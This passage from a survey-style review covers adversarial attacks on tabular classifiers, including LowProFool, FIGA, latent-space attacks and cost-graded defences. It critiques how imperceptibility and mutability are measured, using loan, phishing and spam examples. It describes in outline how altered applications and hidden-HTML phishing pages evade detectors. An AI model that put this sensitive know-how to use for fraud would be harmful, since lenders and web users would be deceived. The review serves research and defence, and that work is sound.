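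| Dataset | FGSM, PGD and BIM | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | close to 100% | 14 to 34% | 20 to 46% |
| COMPAS | 100% | 6 to 9% | 22 to 51% |
| Electricity | 60 to 88% | 2 to 9% | 12 to 39% |

The attacks that minimise $L_2$ distance produced far fewer outliers on these datasets. But on Breast Cancer, even Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool had outlier rates of 67 to 93 percent, so a small distance does not guarantee that a record looks normal.

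It isn't entirely clear what these rates count. The text describes an outlier as a record far from the centre of the data, but the formula again measures distance from the original record. A record that started far from the centre and barely moved would be an outlier by the first definition but not the second.

The benchmark combines proximity, sparsity, deviation and sensitivity into one Imperceptibility Score, where lower is better. It replaces each value $x$ with $\ln(x+1)$ and takes the equally weighted harmonic mean of the results. On a plot of this score against success rate, most of DeepFool's results are in the effective and imperceptible region. Carlini–Wagner's results are split between that region and the imperceptible but ineffective one. FGSM, PGD and BIM are effective but perceptible.

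The harmonic mean undermines this ranking because it depends mostly on the smallest value. Small values are good here, so one excellent result can outweigh three terrible ones, even though the team wanted a weakness on any one measure to noticeably affect the total. Suppose an attack changes every feature, turns every record into an outlier and moves each record an $L_2$ distance of 1, but has a sensitivity of 0.01. Its harmonic mean is 0.04. An attack that scores 0.2 on all four measures has a harmonic mean of 0.18, so it ranks as more perceptible. Something like this could happen on Higgs, a physics dataset, where every attack has a sensitivity of 0.03 or less but FGSM, PGD and BIM mostly have outlier rates of 100 percent.

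The benchmark also gives 0.3 as PGD's common budget for these comparisons, which doesn't match one of its results. Adult has 105 columns after encoding, so the largest possible $L_2$ distance at that budget is $0.3 \times \sqrt{105} \approx 3.07$, but the reported distance for PGD against the neural network is 4.42. The appendix lists 1 as the best budget for that combination, so PGD's changes may look especially perceptible partly because it had a larger budget than stated.

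### Two numbers instead of one score

Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *CaFA*, keep the size of the changes separate from their number. CaFA is an attack on neural networks for tables, and its "standardized $L_\infty$" distance is

$$\max_i \left|\frac{\delta_i}{R_i}\right|,$$

where $R_i$ is the range of feature $i$. Despite the name, it doesn't use the standard deviation. It covers only features with an order, and $L_0$ separately counts how many features of any kind have changed. The attack caps the first number, then tries to reduce the second. Ben-Tov and colleagues use the pair as a rough measure of the attacker's effort, and expect small values to make an attack less conspicuous too.

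With the budget of 1/30, our applicant could change her income by about $16,700 and the hour by 46 minutes, so change A is within the budget and change B isn't. Change C adds nothing to the first number and one to the second. This avoids the fixed distance that one-hot encoding gives to every category swap. But if the data included the $8.7 million borrower, the same budget would let her misstate her income by $290,000.

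### Searching among normal records

Another option is to design the attack to produce records that look normal. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each record into a short list of numbers (8 or 16 in this study) and then rebuild the record from that list. The set of possible lists is called the latent space.

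The attack first compresses a record $x$ to a point $z$ in the latent space. It adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $z$, rebuilds a record $\tilde{x}$ from the result and checks how the classifier responds. It then adjusts $\delta$ to minimise

$$\lambda \cdot \max\left(f(\tilde{x})_y - \max_{i \neq y} f(\tilde{x})_i,\ 0\right) + \|\delta\|_2^2,$$

where $f(\tilde{x})_y$ is the classifier's score for the correct class. The first term falls to zero once the classifier scores another class at least as high. The second keeps the move in the latent space short. Because the autoencoder learned from real records, the rebuilt record should have realistic combinations of values.

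To judge the result, the researchers measure the Mahalanobis distance in the latent space, this time from the centre of the training data. They multiply the success rate by the share of records that are not outliers, and call this the in-distribution success rate. The results against a neural network were:

| Dataset | FGSM: success | FGSM: outliers | FGSM: in-distribution success | Latent attack: success | Latent attack: outliers | Latent attack: in-distribution success |
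|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 95.8% | 78.2% | 20.8% | 51.0% | 16.5% | 42.6% |
| Phishing | 94.6% | 100% | 0% | 98.0% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| German Credit | 98.7% | 78.0% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Electricity | 59.6% | 0% | 59.6% | 80.2% | 3.0% | 77.8% |
| Pendigits | 77.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 85.8% |
| Covertype | 92.4% | 100% | 0% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 56.7% |

The latent attack does better on five of the six datasets. It mostly fails on German Credit because 1,000 records are too few to train the autoencoder well. Even without an attack, the autoencoder gets only about 74 percent of the categories right when it rebuilds a record, so an attacker who used it would change fields needlessly.

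The attack also changes many features. On Adult it altered an average of 4.66 of the 12, and the researchers tried three ways to reduce this, with little effect. The strongest $L_1$ penalty cut the attack's success rate from 51 to 29 percent, but the attack still changed 4.55 features on average. The example with income and rent shows the same conflict, since keeping a record consistent can mean changing several fields together.

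Working in the latent space doesn't by itself guarantee that changed records look normal. When the researchers ran PGD there against the same network on Adult, 79.4 percent of the changed records were outliers, slightly more than for ordinary FGSM. The penalty on long moves seems to matter at least as much as the choice of space.

The comparison is also biased towards the new attack, because the same autoencoder is used both to search for changed records and to test whether they are outliers. A bank's outlier detector would model the data differently and might flag records that this one passes. The threshold printed in the paper is also very high. The formula compares the distance with $\chi^2_{0.95}(k)$ for a latent space with $k$ dimensions, whereas the usual test compares it with the square root of that value. With eight dimensions, the limit is 15.5 instead of 3.9. If the researchers'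 code follows the formula, outlier rates under the usual test could be much higher for every attack.

### Would anyone notice?

Neither the experiment by He and colleagues nor the two later studies asked anyone to look at a changed record, although He and colleagues start from the claim that people easily spot changes to a table. Researchers could test this with a study like the one Sharif's team ran on images, giving loan officers a mix of unaltered and altered applications and checking whether they catch more of the altered ones with high deviation or sensitivity. Until someone does this, we can only guess how these measures relate to what people notice.

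*CatBack* (2025), a study of attacks that plant a hidden trigger in tabular data, says that researchers have no accepted way to calculate how imperceptible such a trigger is. It separates imperceptibility, which concerns human observers and simple statistical checks, from stealthiness, which usually concerns automated defences and manual inspections. This definition of imperceptibility still groups people with statistical checks, although the two may detect different things.

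Statistical tests and loan officers will probably flag different records. An applicant who earns $50,000 but reports $60,000 moves closer to the Lending Club average of about $74,000, so her record looks more normal, but an officer who asks for a payslip will still catch her. Many honest applicants also have unusual records. With a standard deviation of about $62,000, a 95 percent outlier test on income alone would flag everyone who earns more than about $195,500. The bank can't reject all of these people, and if it sends them to an officer for review, the officer will mostly see honest applications.

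Some detectors analyze many records together. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* compares the distribution of values in a column before and after an attack. In its network data, the connection state RST appeared in 371 original records and 257 adversarial ones. Each changed record might look normal on its own, but someone monitoring the totals could still notice the shift. None of the seven properties measures this shift, because each applies to one record at a time.

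The choice of detector can also greatly change the result. On Electricity, *TabAttackBench* classifies 60 to 88 percent of the records changed by FGSM, PGD and BIM as outliers. The latent-space study reports no outliers for FGSM and PGD on the same dataset. The two studies scaled the data differently and used different budgets, so the detector may not explain the whole gap. An outlier rate describes a particular detector on particular data, so a bank that wants to know whether its checks would catch an attack has to run the attack against them.

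## Can a distance reflect what an expert would check?

Ballet and colleagues base their measure of perceptibility on the assumption that an expert concentrates on the few features she thinks decide the case, so an attacker should change only the others. A loan officer with ten minutes for an application, for instance, will probably ask for a payslip and won't check what time the application arrived. In the paper's example, an applicant who could fool the model by overstating her salary misreports the number of her pets instead.

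### The importance-weighted norm

Ballet and colleagues give each feature $j$ a positive weight $v_j$, which represents how likely the expert is to investigate that feature. They multiply each change by its weight and then take a norm:

$$d_v(r) = \|r \odot v\|_p^2.$$

Here $r$ is the perturbation, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Squaring does not affect which of two changes is larger, and the attack described below leaves it out.

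The weights come from the data. Each one is the absolute value of the correlation between the feature and the label, such as whether the borrower repaid. In the invented loan application, change A raises income by half a standard deviation and income has a correlation of 0.30 with repayment, so A scores 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Change B moves the hour by 1.67 standard deviations, but its correlation is only 0.05, so B scores 0.083. Change C has no score, because the method drops categories that have no order. (The published version also rescales the weights to form a vector of length 1, which multiplies both scores by the same number.)

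Income is now the larger change, as the officer would expect. Without the weights, B was more than three times the size of A.

The bank still has to choose a scale when it uses weights. With min-max scaling and the same correlations, A scores 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006 and B scores 0.217 × 0.05 = 0.011, so the hour is again the larger change.

### How LowProFool searches

The attack that uses this norm is LowProFool, short for "low profile". It needs full access to the model, because it follows the gradient of

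$$g(r) = \mathcal{L}(x + r, t) + \lambda \|v \odot r\|_2.$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model is confident that the record does not belong to the target class $t$, which for our applicant is "approve". The second term is the penalty for changing features that the expert would check, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The attack then works as follows:

1. Start from the honest record, with $r = 0$.
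2. Compute the gradient of $g$ and take a step of size $\alpha$ in the opposite direction, which lowers the loss and the penalty combined.
3. Add $r$ to the original record, and clip each feature to the lowest and highest values in the dataset, so that nobody has a negative age.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, keeping every version of the record.
5. Discard the versions that the model still classifies as before, and return the remaining one with the smallest weighted norm.

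To see what the penalty does in a linear model, suppose a bank's score rises by 0.30 for each standard deviation of income and by 0.05 for each standard deviation of the hour, and the applicant is 0.15 short of approval. Let $w_j$ be the effect of feature $j$ on the score. The smallest change that gains approval moves each feature in proportion to $w_j$ when measured in plain $L_2$, and in proportion to $w_j / v_j^2$ when measured in the weighted norm.

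| What the attack minimises | Income | Hour | Plain $L_2$, in standard deviations | Weighted norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain norm | +$9,730 | +15 minutes | 0.49 | 0.146 |
| Weighted norm | +$5,000 | +4.5 hours | 1.52 | 0.106 |

The weighted attack roughly halves the false income and triples the plain distance. In this example, the model relies on the two features in the same ratio as the expert does. If the model relied on the hour as heavily as on income, with an effect of 0.30 for each, the weighted attack would need only $270 of false income and a delay of just under an hour and a half, and its weighted norm would fall to 0.025. Ballet and colleagues likewise attribute their adversarial examples to a mismatch between the features the model relies on and the features given high weights.

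### Results on credit data

Ballet and colleagues trained a neural network on each of four credit datasets and attacked 250 records from each. They compared LowProFool with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest plain $L_2$ change.

| Dataset | Success: LowProFool | Success: DeepFool | Plain norm: LowProFool | Plain norm: DeepFool | Weighted norm: LowProFool | Weighted norm: DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
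| German Credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Default Credit Card | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian Credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

LowProFool's weighted norms are 20 to 60 percent lower than DeepFool's, while its plain norms are 1.7 times as large on average. (The fast gradient sign method did badly, with success rates between 0 and 59 percent.)

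Each attack does better than the other on the measure it tries to minimise, as we should expect from any two working attacks. This would probably happen with almost any set of weights, including ones that had nothing to do with experts. The more informative result is that avoiding the heavily weighted features lowered LowProFool's success rate by between 3 and 14 percentage points.

The averages cover only successful attacks, so the two methods are compared on partly different records. LowProFool tends to fail on records that are far from the decision boundary and whose shortest route across it runs through heavily weighted features. DeepFool's average includes most of those records. But this can't explain much of the gap on German Credit. LowProFool's average would match DeepFool's only if the 6 percent of records where it failed had weighted norms about 17 times as large as those of its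 successes.

Ballet and colleagues also compared each change with the weighted distance from the original record to its nearest neighbour, the most similar real record in the data. On Default Credit Card, the average change was 6 percent of that distance. They take this as a sign that the altered record still resembles the original more than it resembles anyone else's. The average was 23 percent on Lending Club and 43 percent on German Credit. On Australian Credit, it was nearly four times the distance to the nearest neighbour, so by the same reasoning those altered records were not close to their originals.

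### Correlations in place of an expert

No expert took part in the experiment. Ballet and colleagues chose correlations because they were simple and thought they might replicate an expert's intuition, but said other definitions could also be used. Later summaries sometimes present the correlations as expert judgment. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* describes LowProFool as sparing features "deemed important by domain experts", but it spares features that correlate with the label.

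A feature's correlation with default can be a poor guide to whether a loan officer would check it. Her choice depends partly on what she can check quickly, such as income on a payslip or age on an identity card. Correlation also measures only a straight-line relationship. If the youngest and oldest borrowers both default more often than those in the middle, age could have a correlation near zero. An applicant could then misstate her age by thirty years and add almost nothing to the weighted distance, even though her date of birth is on her identity card.

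Taking the weights from the data creates a further problem. LowProFool depends on a difference between what the model has learned and what the expert knows, but the correlations used as weights come from the same labels the model learned from. An expert's most useful knowledge, such as which employers issue unreliable payslips, may not be in the table.

The weighted norm also scores each column separately. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, it gives a change in income the same size whether or not the false income is consistent with the rest of the application.

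### A second test, on medical records

In He and colleagues' comparison of attacks, LowProFool's success rates were close to DeepFool's. On Diabetes, its $L_2$ distances were 2.1 to 2.8 times DeepFool's, depending on the model. On Breast Cancer, they were larger on two models and smaller on the third, logistic regression (1.30, against 1.70 for DeepFool). He and colleagues concluded that LowProFool was the most perceptible of the three attacks without a budget.

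They did not measure the weighted norm that LowProFool minimises. Ballet and colleagues predicted a larger plain distance, so these averages aren't evidence against the attack.

Two Diabetes records are more troubling. Glucose and body mass index are the two strongest predictors in the logistic regression, so an attack that spares important features should change them little. In one record, LowProFool raised glucose from 86 to 199 and body mass index from 30.2 to 67.1. In the other, it raised them from 74 and 29.7 to the same two values. The identical endpoints suggest that the attack pushed both features up until the clipping step stopped them at the highest values in the data.

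The other features show what went wrong. The last column below divides LowProFool's change to the first record by DeepFool's:

| Feature | Original | DeepFool | LowProFool | Ratio of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 86 | 159.5 | 199 | 1.54 |
| Body mass index | 30.2 | 49.0 | 67.1 | 1.96 |
| Blood pressure | 68 | 62.21 | 56.17 | 2.04 |
| Skin thickness | 28 | 30.24 | 32.57 | 2.04 |
| Insulin | 71 | 51.32 | 30.80 | 2.04 |
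| Age | 24 | 32.69 | 41.74 | 2.04 |

Apart from the two features that seem to have reached their limits, LowProFool changed everything by 2.04 times as much as DeepFool. In the second record, the same four features moved 1.34 times as far. So LowProFool went in the same direction as DeepFool and simply kept going. Importance weights should have altered the proportions between features, and here they had no visible effect. Since all six features moved further than under DeepFool, their combined weighted norm must also be larger, whatever the weights. (Diabetes has two more features, whose values aren't shown for these records.)

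The published algorithm returns the least perceptible successful change it finds, so it should have stopped near DeepFool's version of the record, which lies on the same path. It may have jumped past that version in a single large step, the penalty may have been too weak at $\lambda = 0.5$, or the software may differ from the published algorithm. *TabAttackBench* calls LowProFool an updated version of DeepFool, and that description fits these two records better than it fits the 2019 paper.

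He and colleagues picked the two records to illustrate unrealistic values, so we can't tell how common the problem was. But if it was common, we can learn little from their test about whether importance weights work, because the weights weren't guiding the attack.

### Fields that fraud investigators check

*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, by researchers at Sony, separates whether an investigator checks a feature from how much the model relies on it. For each feature, $h$ is 1 if investigators check it and 0 if they don't, and $v$ is its importance to the model. The size of a perturbation $p$ is

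$$n = \|p\,(\alpha h + \beta[(1-h)(1-v) + hv])\|_\gamma,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is the type of norm, such as $L_2$. At the extremes of importance, the weights are:

| | Model relies on it ($v = 1$) | Model ignores it ($v = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators check it | $\alpha + \beta$ | $\alpha$ |
| Investigators don't check it | 0 | $\beta$ |

Because of the zero, an attacker can change an unchecked but important feature by any amount without increasing the distance. The $\beta$ in the bottom row is odd for a measure of visibility, since nobody would notice a change to a feature that nobody checks. The Sony team penalise such changes because they don't help the attack. Their norm therefore measures how unattractive a change is to an attacker, which depends only partly on visibility.

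They tested it on German Credit with a gradient-boosted tree model. The model rejected any application with a risk score above 0.192, but the standard attacks stopped searching once the score fell below 0.5. At first, none of them succeeded. With the threshold set to 0.192, three attacks that need only the model's outputs each succeeded on all 82 risky applications that the model had correctly rejected.

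The Sony team assumed that investigators would mainly check 10 of the 20 fields, including the purpose and amount of the loan. They counted how many times each attack changed one of those 10. In the last set of runs, they also limited the attacks to a list of editable fields, which excluded four fields: age, credit history, guarantors, and personal status and sex.

| Attack | Standard norm | Custom norm | Custom norm, four fields fixed |
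|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 159 | 133 | 153 |

The custom norm cut the Boundary attack's changes to checked fields by 64 percent, from about seven per application to fewer than three. It cut the other two totals by 16 percent. ZOO with the standard norm changed fewer checked fields than Boundary with the custom norm, so an attacker who wanted to avoid the ten checked fields would gain more from choosing the right attack than from changing the norm.

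The paper's abstract says the new adversarial examples are "less perceptible when analyzed by humans". These counts are the only evidence for that claim. No person examined the altered applications, and the team chose the ten fields themselves. A count also treats a tiny change to the loan amount the same as a tenfold increase.

One of their examples shows that how easily an expert could spot a change depends on which field is altered. ZOO flipped a rejection by changing only the applicant's checking account status, from A12 (a balance of up to 200 Deutschmarks) to A14 (no checking account), which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. The Sony team call such examples highly imperceptible because so little changes. However, if the account is with the same bank, an officer can check in moments whether it exists.

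They also submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a fraud detector in commercial use. The detector gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original and accepted six automatically, without human review. Those six are good evidence that the attack can fool a working model, but they don't show whether an investigator would have noticed the changes.

### Attacking the important features

*Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) explicitly rejects the advice to leave important features alone. Its attack, FIGA, changes those features first.

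FIGA ranks the features with any standard measure of importance and takes the top $n$. For each one, it compares the average phishing page with the average legitimate page and moves the attacker's page towards the legitimate side. If legitimate web addresses are longer on average, it lengthens the phishing address. After min-max scaling, each of the $n$ features moves by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\sum_i x_i,$$

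clipped so that the result stays between 0 and 1. The budget $\varepsilon$ is thus a fraction of the record's own total, and a page with larger values can change more. The attacker needs to know the features and their averages but doesn't need access to the model.

When FIGA could change the numbers freely, it succeeded 94 percent of the time on average across four phishing datasets and Adult, but the size of the change varied widely. On the main phishing dataset, it fooled logistic regression every time by changing six features with $\varepsilon = 0.246$. To fool a random forest 96 percent of the time, it needed $\varepsilon = 4$, which means the total change before clipping was four times the total of the values in the original record.

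Gressel and colleagues then built 10,000 working phishing pages, adding only hidden HTML so that each page looked the same to a visitor. The abstract gives an average success rate of 13.05 percent for these pages, but the introduction gives 52 percent. Both figures are far below 94 percent, mainly because many of the changes counted in the 94 percent would have altered or broken the page.

Most of the disagreement with Ballet and colleagues comes from assuming different observers. A loan officer reads the same fields as the model, so a field that matters to one plausibly matters to the other. A phishing detector counts links, scripts and tags in the source code, while the visitor sees only the finished page. An attacker can add hundreds of hidden links that the visitor won't see but that may matter a great deal to the detector.

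### Importance as a guide for defence

Defenders can use the same correlations in the opposite way. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, study adversarial training, in which a model learns from records that an attack has already altered. They replace the usual budget $\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon$ with

$$\|\Omega\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon,$$

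where the matrix $\Omega$ sets how far each feature, or combination of features, can move. In one version, $\Omega$ divides each change by the feature's correlation with the label, so the best predictors can move the most.

Applied to our loan application, before a final rescaling that affects both numbers equally, this gives:

| Use of the correlations | A: income | B: hour |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by them (Ballet and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.083 |
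| Divide by them (Erdemir and colleagues) | 1.67 | 33.3 |

Change B goes from about half the size of A to twenty times the size of A. The second row would put the two changes in the wrong order if it were meant to measure what an officer would notice. But Erdemir and colleagues want to decide which changes a model should be trained to resist, and it makes sense to focus that training on the features that most affect the model's answer.

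Erdemir and colleagues tested their defences on 155 records that LowProFool had produced from German Credit. At every budget, all the non-uniform versions caught more of these records than ordinary adversarial training did. The version based on correlations was the best at only two budgets, which surprised them because LowProFool uses correlations too. The result seems less surprising given that LowProFool is designed to avoid changing the features that this version trains the model to protect.

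In Erdemir and colleagues' work on malware, experts contribute something more concrete. They know which features an attack can change, so nobody has to guess which ones a reviewer will read. Some attacks disguise a malicious Windows program by adding bytes that don't affect how it runs, and this can alter only three groups of the 2,381 features in the dataset. Erdemir and colleagues trained one model against changes to those groups alone and treated it as the best case. In most settings, the next best defence used a budget based on the Mahalanobis distance, with the covariances taken from harmless programs.

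The choice of distance also affects how robust a model appears to be. Erdemir and colleagues tested one spam detector with three budgets, trying to prove for each of 1,000 known spammers that no change within the budget could make the detector accept them. They succeeded for 34.7 percent of the spammers with an ordinary budget, 76.8 percent with a budget weighted by correlations, and 80.2 percent with one based on the Mahalanobis distance. Each budget allows a different set of changes, so the higher percentages indicate a safer detector only if real spammers make the kinds of changes those budgets allow.

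### What do analysts notice?

A limited search found no study in which analysts try to pick altered records out of a table. The phishing experiments mentioned at the start come closest, but their participants judged web pages. Ballet and colleagues had to guess what an expert would look at in a table, and so did the Sony team.

Better data on what analysts check would help, but a weighted norm is not well suited to using it. Ballet and colleagues describe a weight as the likelihood that an expert will investigate a feature, but multiply it by the size of the change. An analyst who checks a payslip will catch a $1,000 lie about income as surely as a $10,000 one, yet the weighted norm counts the first as a tenth the size of the second.

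Suppose officers verify income in 60 percent of applications and rent in 30 percent, independently of each other, and always catch a lie when they verify the field. An applicant who lies about both has a 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 percent chance of going undetected, however large the lies are. If she lies only about her rent, her chance is 70 percent. The size of a lie matters more when an officer only glances at the form, because an extreme income stands out even without documents. A bank could estimate from its own case files how often its officers verify each field, but not how large a false value has to be before an officer becomes suspicious.

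## Which features can an attacker change at all?

Mutability describes whether an attacker can change a feature, in which direction, and with how much effort. When a loan officer verifies income, for example, lying takes more effort because the applicant needs a forged payslip as well as a false number. Verification also catches some lies, but that effect is separate from mutability.

The simplest approach is a yes-or-no list. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, researchers typically mask the features they consider immutable and let the attack change only the others. The review counts a feature as immutable if it is fixed by nature, such as a blood group, or if changing it would be too expensive or impractical. But there are several different reasons why a feature might be hard to change:

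| Kind of feature | Example | How an attacker could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in fact | Blood group, measured by a hospital | Impossible |
| Fixed by someone else's records | Past defaults, reported by a credit bureau | Tamper with the records |
| Changeable in one direction | Age of a bank account | Wait, which can only increase it |
| Changeable by a false statement | Income on an unchecked form | Type a different number |
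| Changeable by a real action | Hour of an application | Apply at another time |
| Computed from other fields | Debt divided by income | Change the debt or the income |

Whether an attacker can change a feature depends on how its value gets into the record. Someone applying to a bank can type a false date of birth into an online form, even though their real one can't change. The date is fixed only if the bank takes it from a source that the applicant can't alter.

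### The loan application again

Change B, which moves the application from 10:00 to 15:00, is the easiest of the three. The applicant waits five hours, and nothing in her record is false. The reverse change would take 19 hours, because she would have to wait until the next morning.

Change C, the different education category, takes one false answer if the bank doesn't check degrees. If the bank asks the university, she would need years to earn a new degree before she could claim it, but she can still leave out one she has.

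The difficulty of change A depends on how the lender finds out her income:

| Source of the income figure | Kind of feature | What it takes to add $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's word | Changeable by a false statement | Typing a different number |
| Payslips that she supplies | Changeable downwards only, unless she forges one | Forging a payslip |
| The tax office | Fixed by someone else's records | Earning $10,000 more |

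With payslips, she can hide a second job but can't invent one. No distance between records can tell the three cases apart.

### Two meanings of "immutable"

He and colleagues call a feature immutable if it inherently can't be changed or if it shouldn't be changed for ethical or practical reasons. They argue that changing an applicant's gender, age or ethnic group to influence a loan decision would be biased, so an attack shouldn't be allowed to do it.

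Ethical objections don't limit an attacker, though. An applicant who is willing to lie about her income won't be deterred because researchers think it improper to change the race field. If she reports her own race and nobody checks it, lying about it is as easy as ticking any other box.

He and colleagues treated race, sex and marital status as immutable in the Adult census data, then counted how often each attack changed them. DeepFool altered them in these shares of its 6,513 adversarial examples:

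| Model under attack | Race | Sex | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 9.95% | 5.3% | 16.83% |
| Logistic regression | 0.26% | 0.25% | 7.2% |
| Linear support vector classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other three attacks never changed these fields, but He and colleagues attribute this to the one-hot encoding, since the attacks are not designed to protect immutable features.

These percentages don't show whether DeepFool needed to make the changes it made. It may have changed someone's race in a record where changing their working hours would have been enough. To find out, researchers would have to mask the three fields and run the attack again.

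Marital status is an odd choice for this list, because people marry and divorce, and they can also give a false answer on a form. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) uses the same census data but lets a divorced or separated person claim never to have married, and it assigns this change one of the lowest costs in its scheme.

Masking a feature for ethical reasons can also hide a fault in the model. On COMPAS, the reoffending data, DeepFool changed race in eight of its examples against logistic regression and never changed sex. He and colleagues explain that race affected that model's predictions considerably and sex affected them little. An attack that can't change race would not reveal this effect, which anyone using the model should want to know about.

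The ethical meaning makes more sense when a lender tells a refused applicant what she could do to be approved. It would be unacceptable to tell her to be a different race, even if changing that feature would change the model's decision.

### Grading the difficulty

A mask treats every change as either free or impossible. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, use four grades instead: negligible, low, medium and high cost. An expert grades each feature twice, once for increases and once for decreases, after considering:

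- how much money the change would cost the attacker;
- whether it would stop the attack from doing its job, as when a site that secretly mines cryptocurrency removes its mining code;
- whether it would look suspicious;
- whether the attacker needs to raise the value or lower it;
- whether the attacker starts from a malicious example or a harmless one.

They applied the scheme to spam links on Twitter, using 25 features of the links and the accounts that posted them. Some of the grades are very lopsided:

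| Feature | Decrease | Increase | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web domains per server address, for the final pages | High | Negligible | Spreading the pages out means renting more servers |
| Server addresses per final page | Low | High | Each page needs more servers |
| Distance covered by a chain of redirects | High | Negligible | Spammers have little control over where their machines are |
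| Number of tweets by the account | Negligible | Medium | Very active accounts stand out |

The grades determine how far each feature can move. If a feature has the value $x$, the attacker can choose anything in the interval

$$[x - l,\; x + h],$$

where $l$ depends on the grade for decreases and $h$ on the grade for increases. In one version, a feature can move by 12 percent of its maximum if the cost is negligible, 6 percent if it is low, 3 percent if it is medium, and not at all if it is high.

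Incomes at our invented bank go up to $500,000. The applicant could overstate hers by up to $30,000 if the bank graded that lie as low cost, or by up to $15,000 if the grade was medium. Change A is within both limits. If the bank got its figures from the tax office and graded the lie as high cost, she couldn't make change A at all.

The scheme does worse on change B. Even when it grades the cost of changing a feature as negligible, it allows a move of only 12 percent of 23 hours, or about 2 hours 46 minutes, so it rules out a five-hour wait that costs her almost nothing. The grades distinguish easy changes from hard ones, but each limit is a fraction of the column's scale. The limits also apply to each feature separately, so an attacker can move every feature to its limit at once.

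### Training with the grades

Chen and colleagues used these intervals to train decision trees. A tree sorts records with a series of thresholds, such as whether an account has posted more than 1,000 tweets. Ordinary training chooses the threshold that best separates spam from legitimate tweets. The new method finds the records that an attacker could move across each threshold and assigns each one to whichever side makes the split worse. It then chooses the threshold that best separates the tweets with those records in their worst positions.

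They illustrate this with six records. The ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can push two of them across it, leaving four correct. Another threshold classifies only five correctly, but all five stay correct under attack.

To test the trained models, they used an attacker who knows the whole model and finds the cheapest successful change. Features run from 0 to 1, and the attacker pays 1, 2 or 4 per unit for changes of negligible, low or medium cost and can't make high-cost changes. Some of the results were:

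| Training method | Accuracy | Legitimate tweets flagged | Average cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Every feature can move by 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Every feature can move by 0.10 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |
| Graded: 0.12, 0.06, 0.03, 0 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Graded: 0.09, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |

The paper's main claim is that graded training made evasion 10.6 times as expensive, based on comparing the fourth row with the first. Training with a uniform range of 0.10 made it 15.6 times as expensive, but that model is hardly usable because it flags nearly one in eight legitimate tweets. So the advantage of the grades is that they add robustness with fewer false alarms. The last model, for instance, beats the one with a uniform range of 0.03 in every column.

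Some of the improvement over ordinary training may also come from model size, since the ordinary model had 30 trees and the others had 150 deeper ones.

Preparing for a stronger attacker did not always help. When Chen and colleagues widened the ranges in the fourth row to 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08, the cost of evasion fell from 0.106 to 0.034, and the share of legitimate tweets flagged rose to 9.62 percent. They conclude that a defender has to try several ranges to find a good one.

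The test also can't detect a wrong grade, because the same grades determine both the ranges used in training and the attacker's costs in the test. If spammers can buy servers more easily than Chen and colleagues think, the defence and its evaluation are wrong in the same way.

### Rules and a shared budget

TREANT, the method that lets a divorced person claim never to have married, gives the attacker a list of rules and a total budget $K$. Each rule has the form

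$$[a,b] \xrightarrow{f}_k [\delta_l, \delta_u],$$

which means that if feature $f$ is between $a$ and $b$, the attacker can pay $k$ to add any amount from $\delta_l$ to $\delta_u$. The attacker can combine and repeat rules until the budget runs out. In an example from *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020), which reuses this model, an attacker with a budget of 10 spends 5 to change the record (6, 8) to (5, 8), and the tree reverses its answer.

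The rules can handle categories and one-way changes, and the shared budget stops the attacker from changing everything at once. For the census data, Calzavara and colleagues wrote six rules:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Someone who never worked claims to work without pay | 1 |
| A divorced or separated person claims never to have married | 1 |
| Anyone gives their occupation as "other service" | 1 |
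| Lower the stated education by one level | 20 |
| Add up to $2,000 of capital gains | 50 |
| Add up to four hours to the working week | 100 |

A budget of 30 is too small for the attacker to change capital gains or working hours. A budget of 120 covers one step down in education plus either four extra working hours or $4,000 of capital gains.

The attacker can only lower a person's education level, which makes sense if leaving out a degree is easier than inventing one. The costs are harder to justify, since Calzavara and colleagues don't explain why exaggerating one's working hours costs 100 times as much as lying about a divorce. They chose which features to include based on their importance and the distribution of their values, neither of which shows whether an attacker can change them.

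This is a bigger problem in their data on credit card defaults. One rule lets the attacker raise the amount of credit the customer has been given by 20,000 New Taiwan dollars, at a cost of 10. Lenders set this amount and keep their own records of it, so a customer can't change it by lying. Two other rules, also at a cost of 10 each, reduce a payment delay by a month and a bill by 4,000 dollars. A customer might do either by actually paying, but then she may really have become less likely to default.

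### What TREANT achieved

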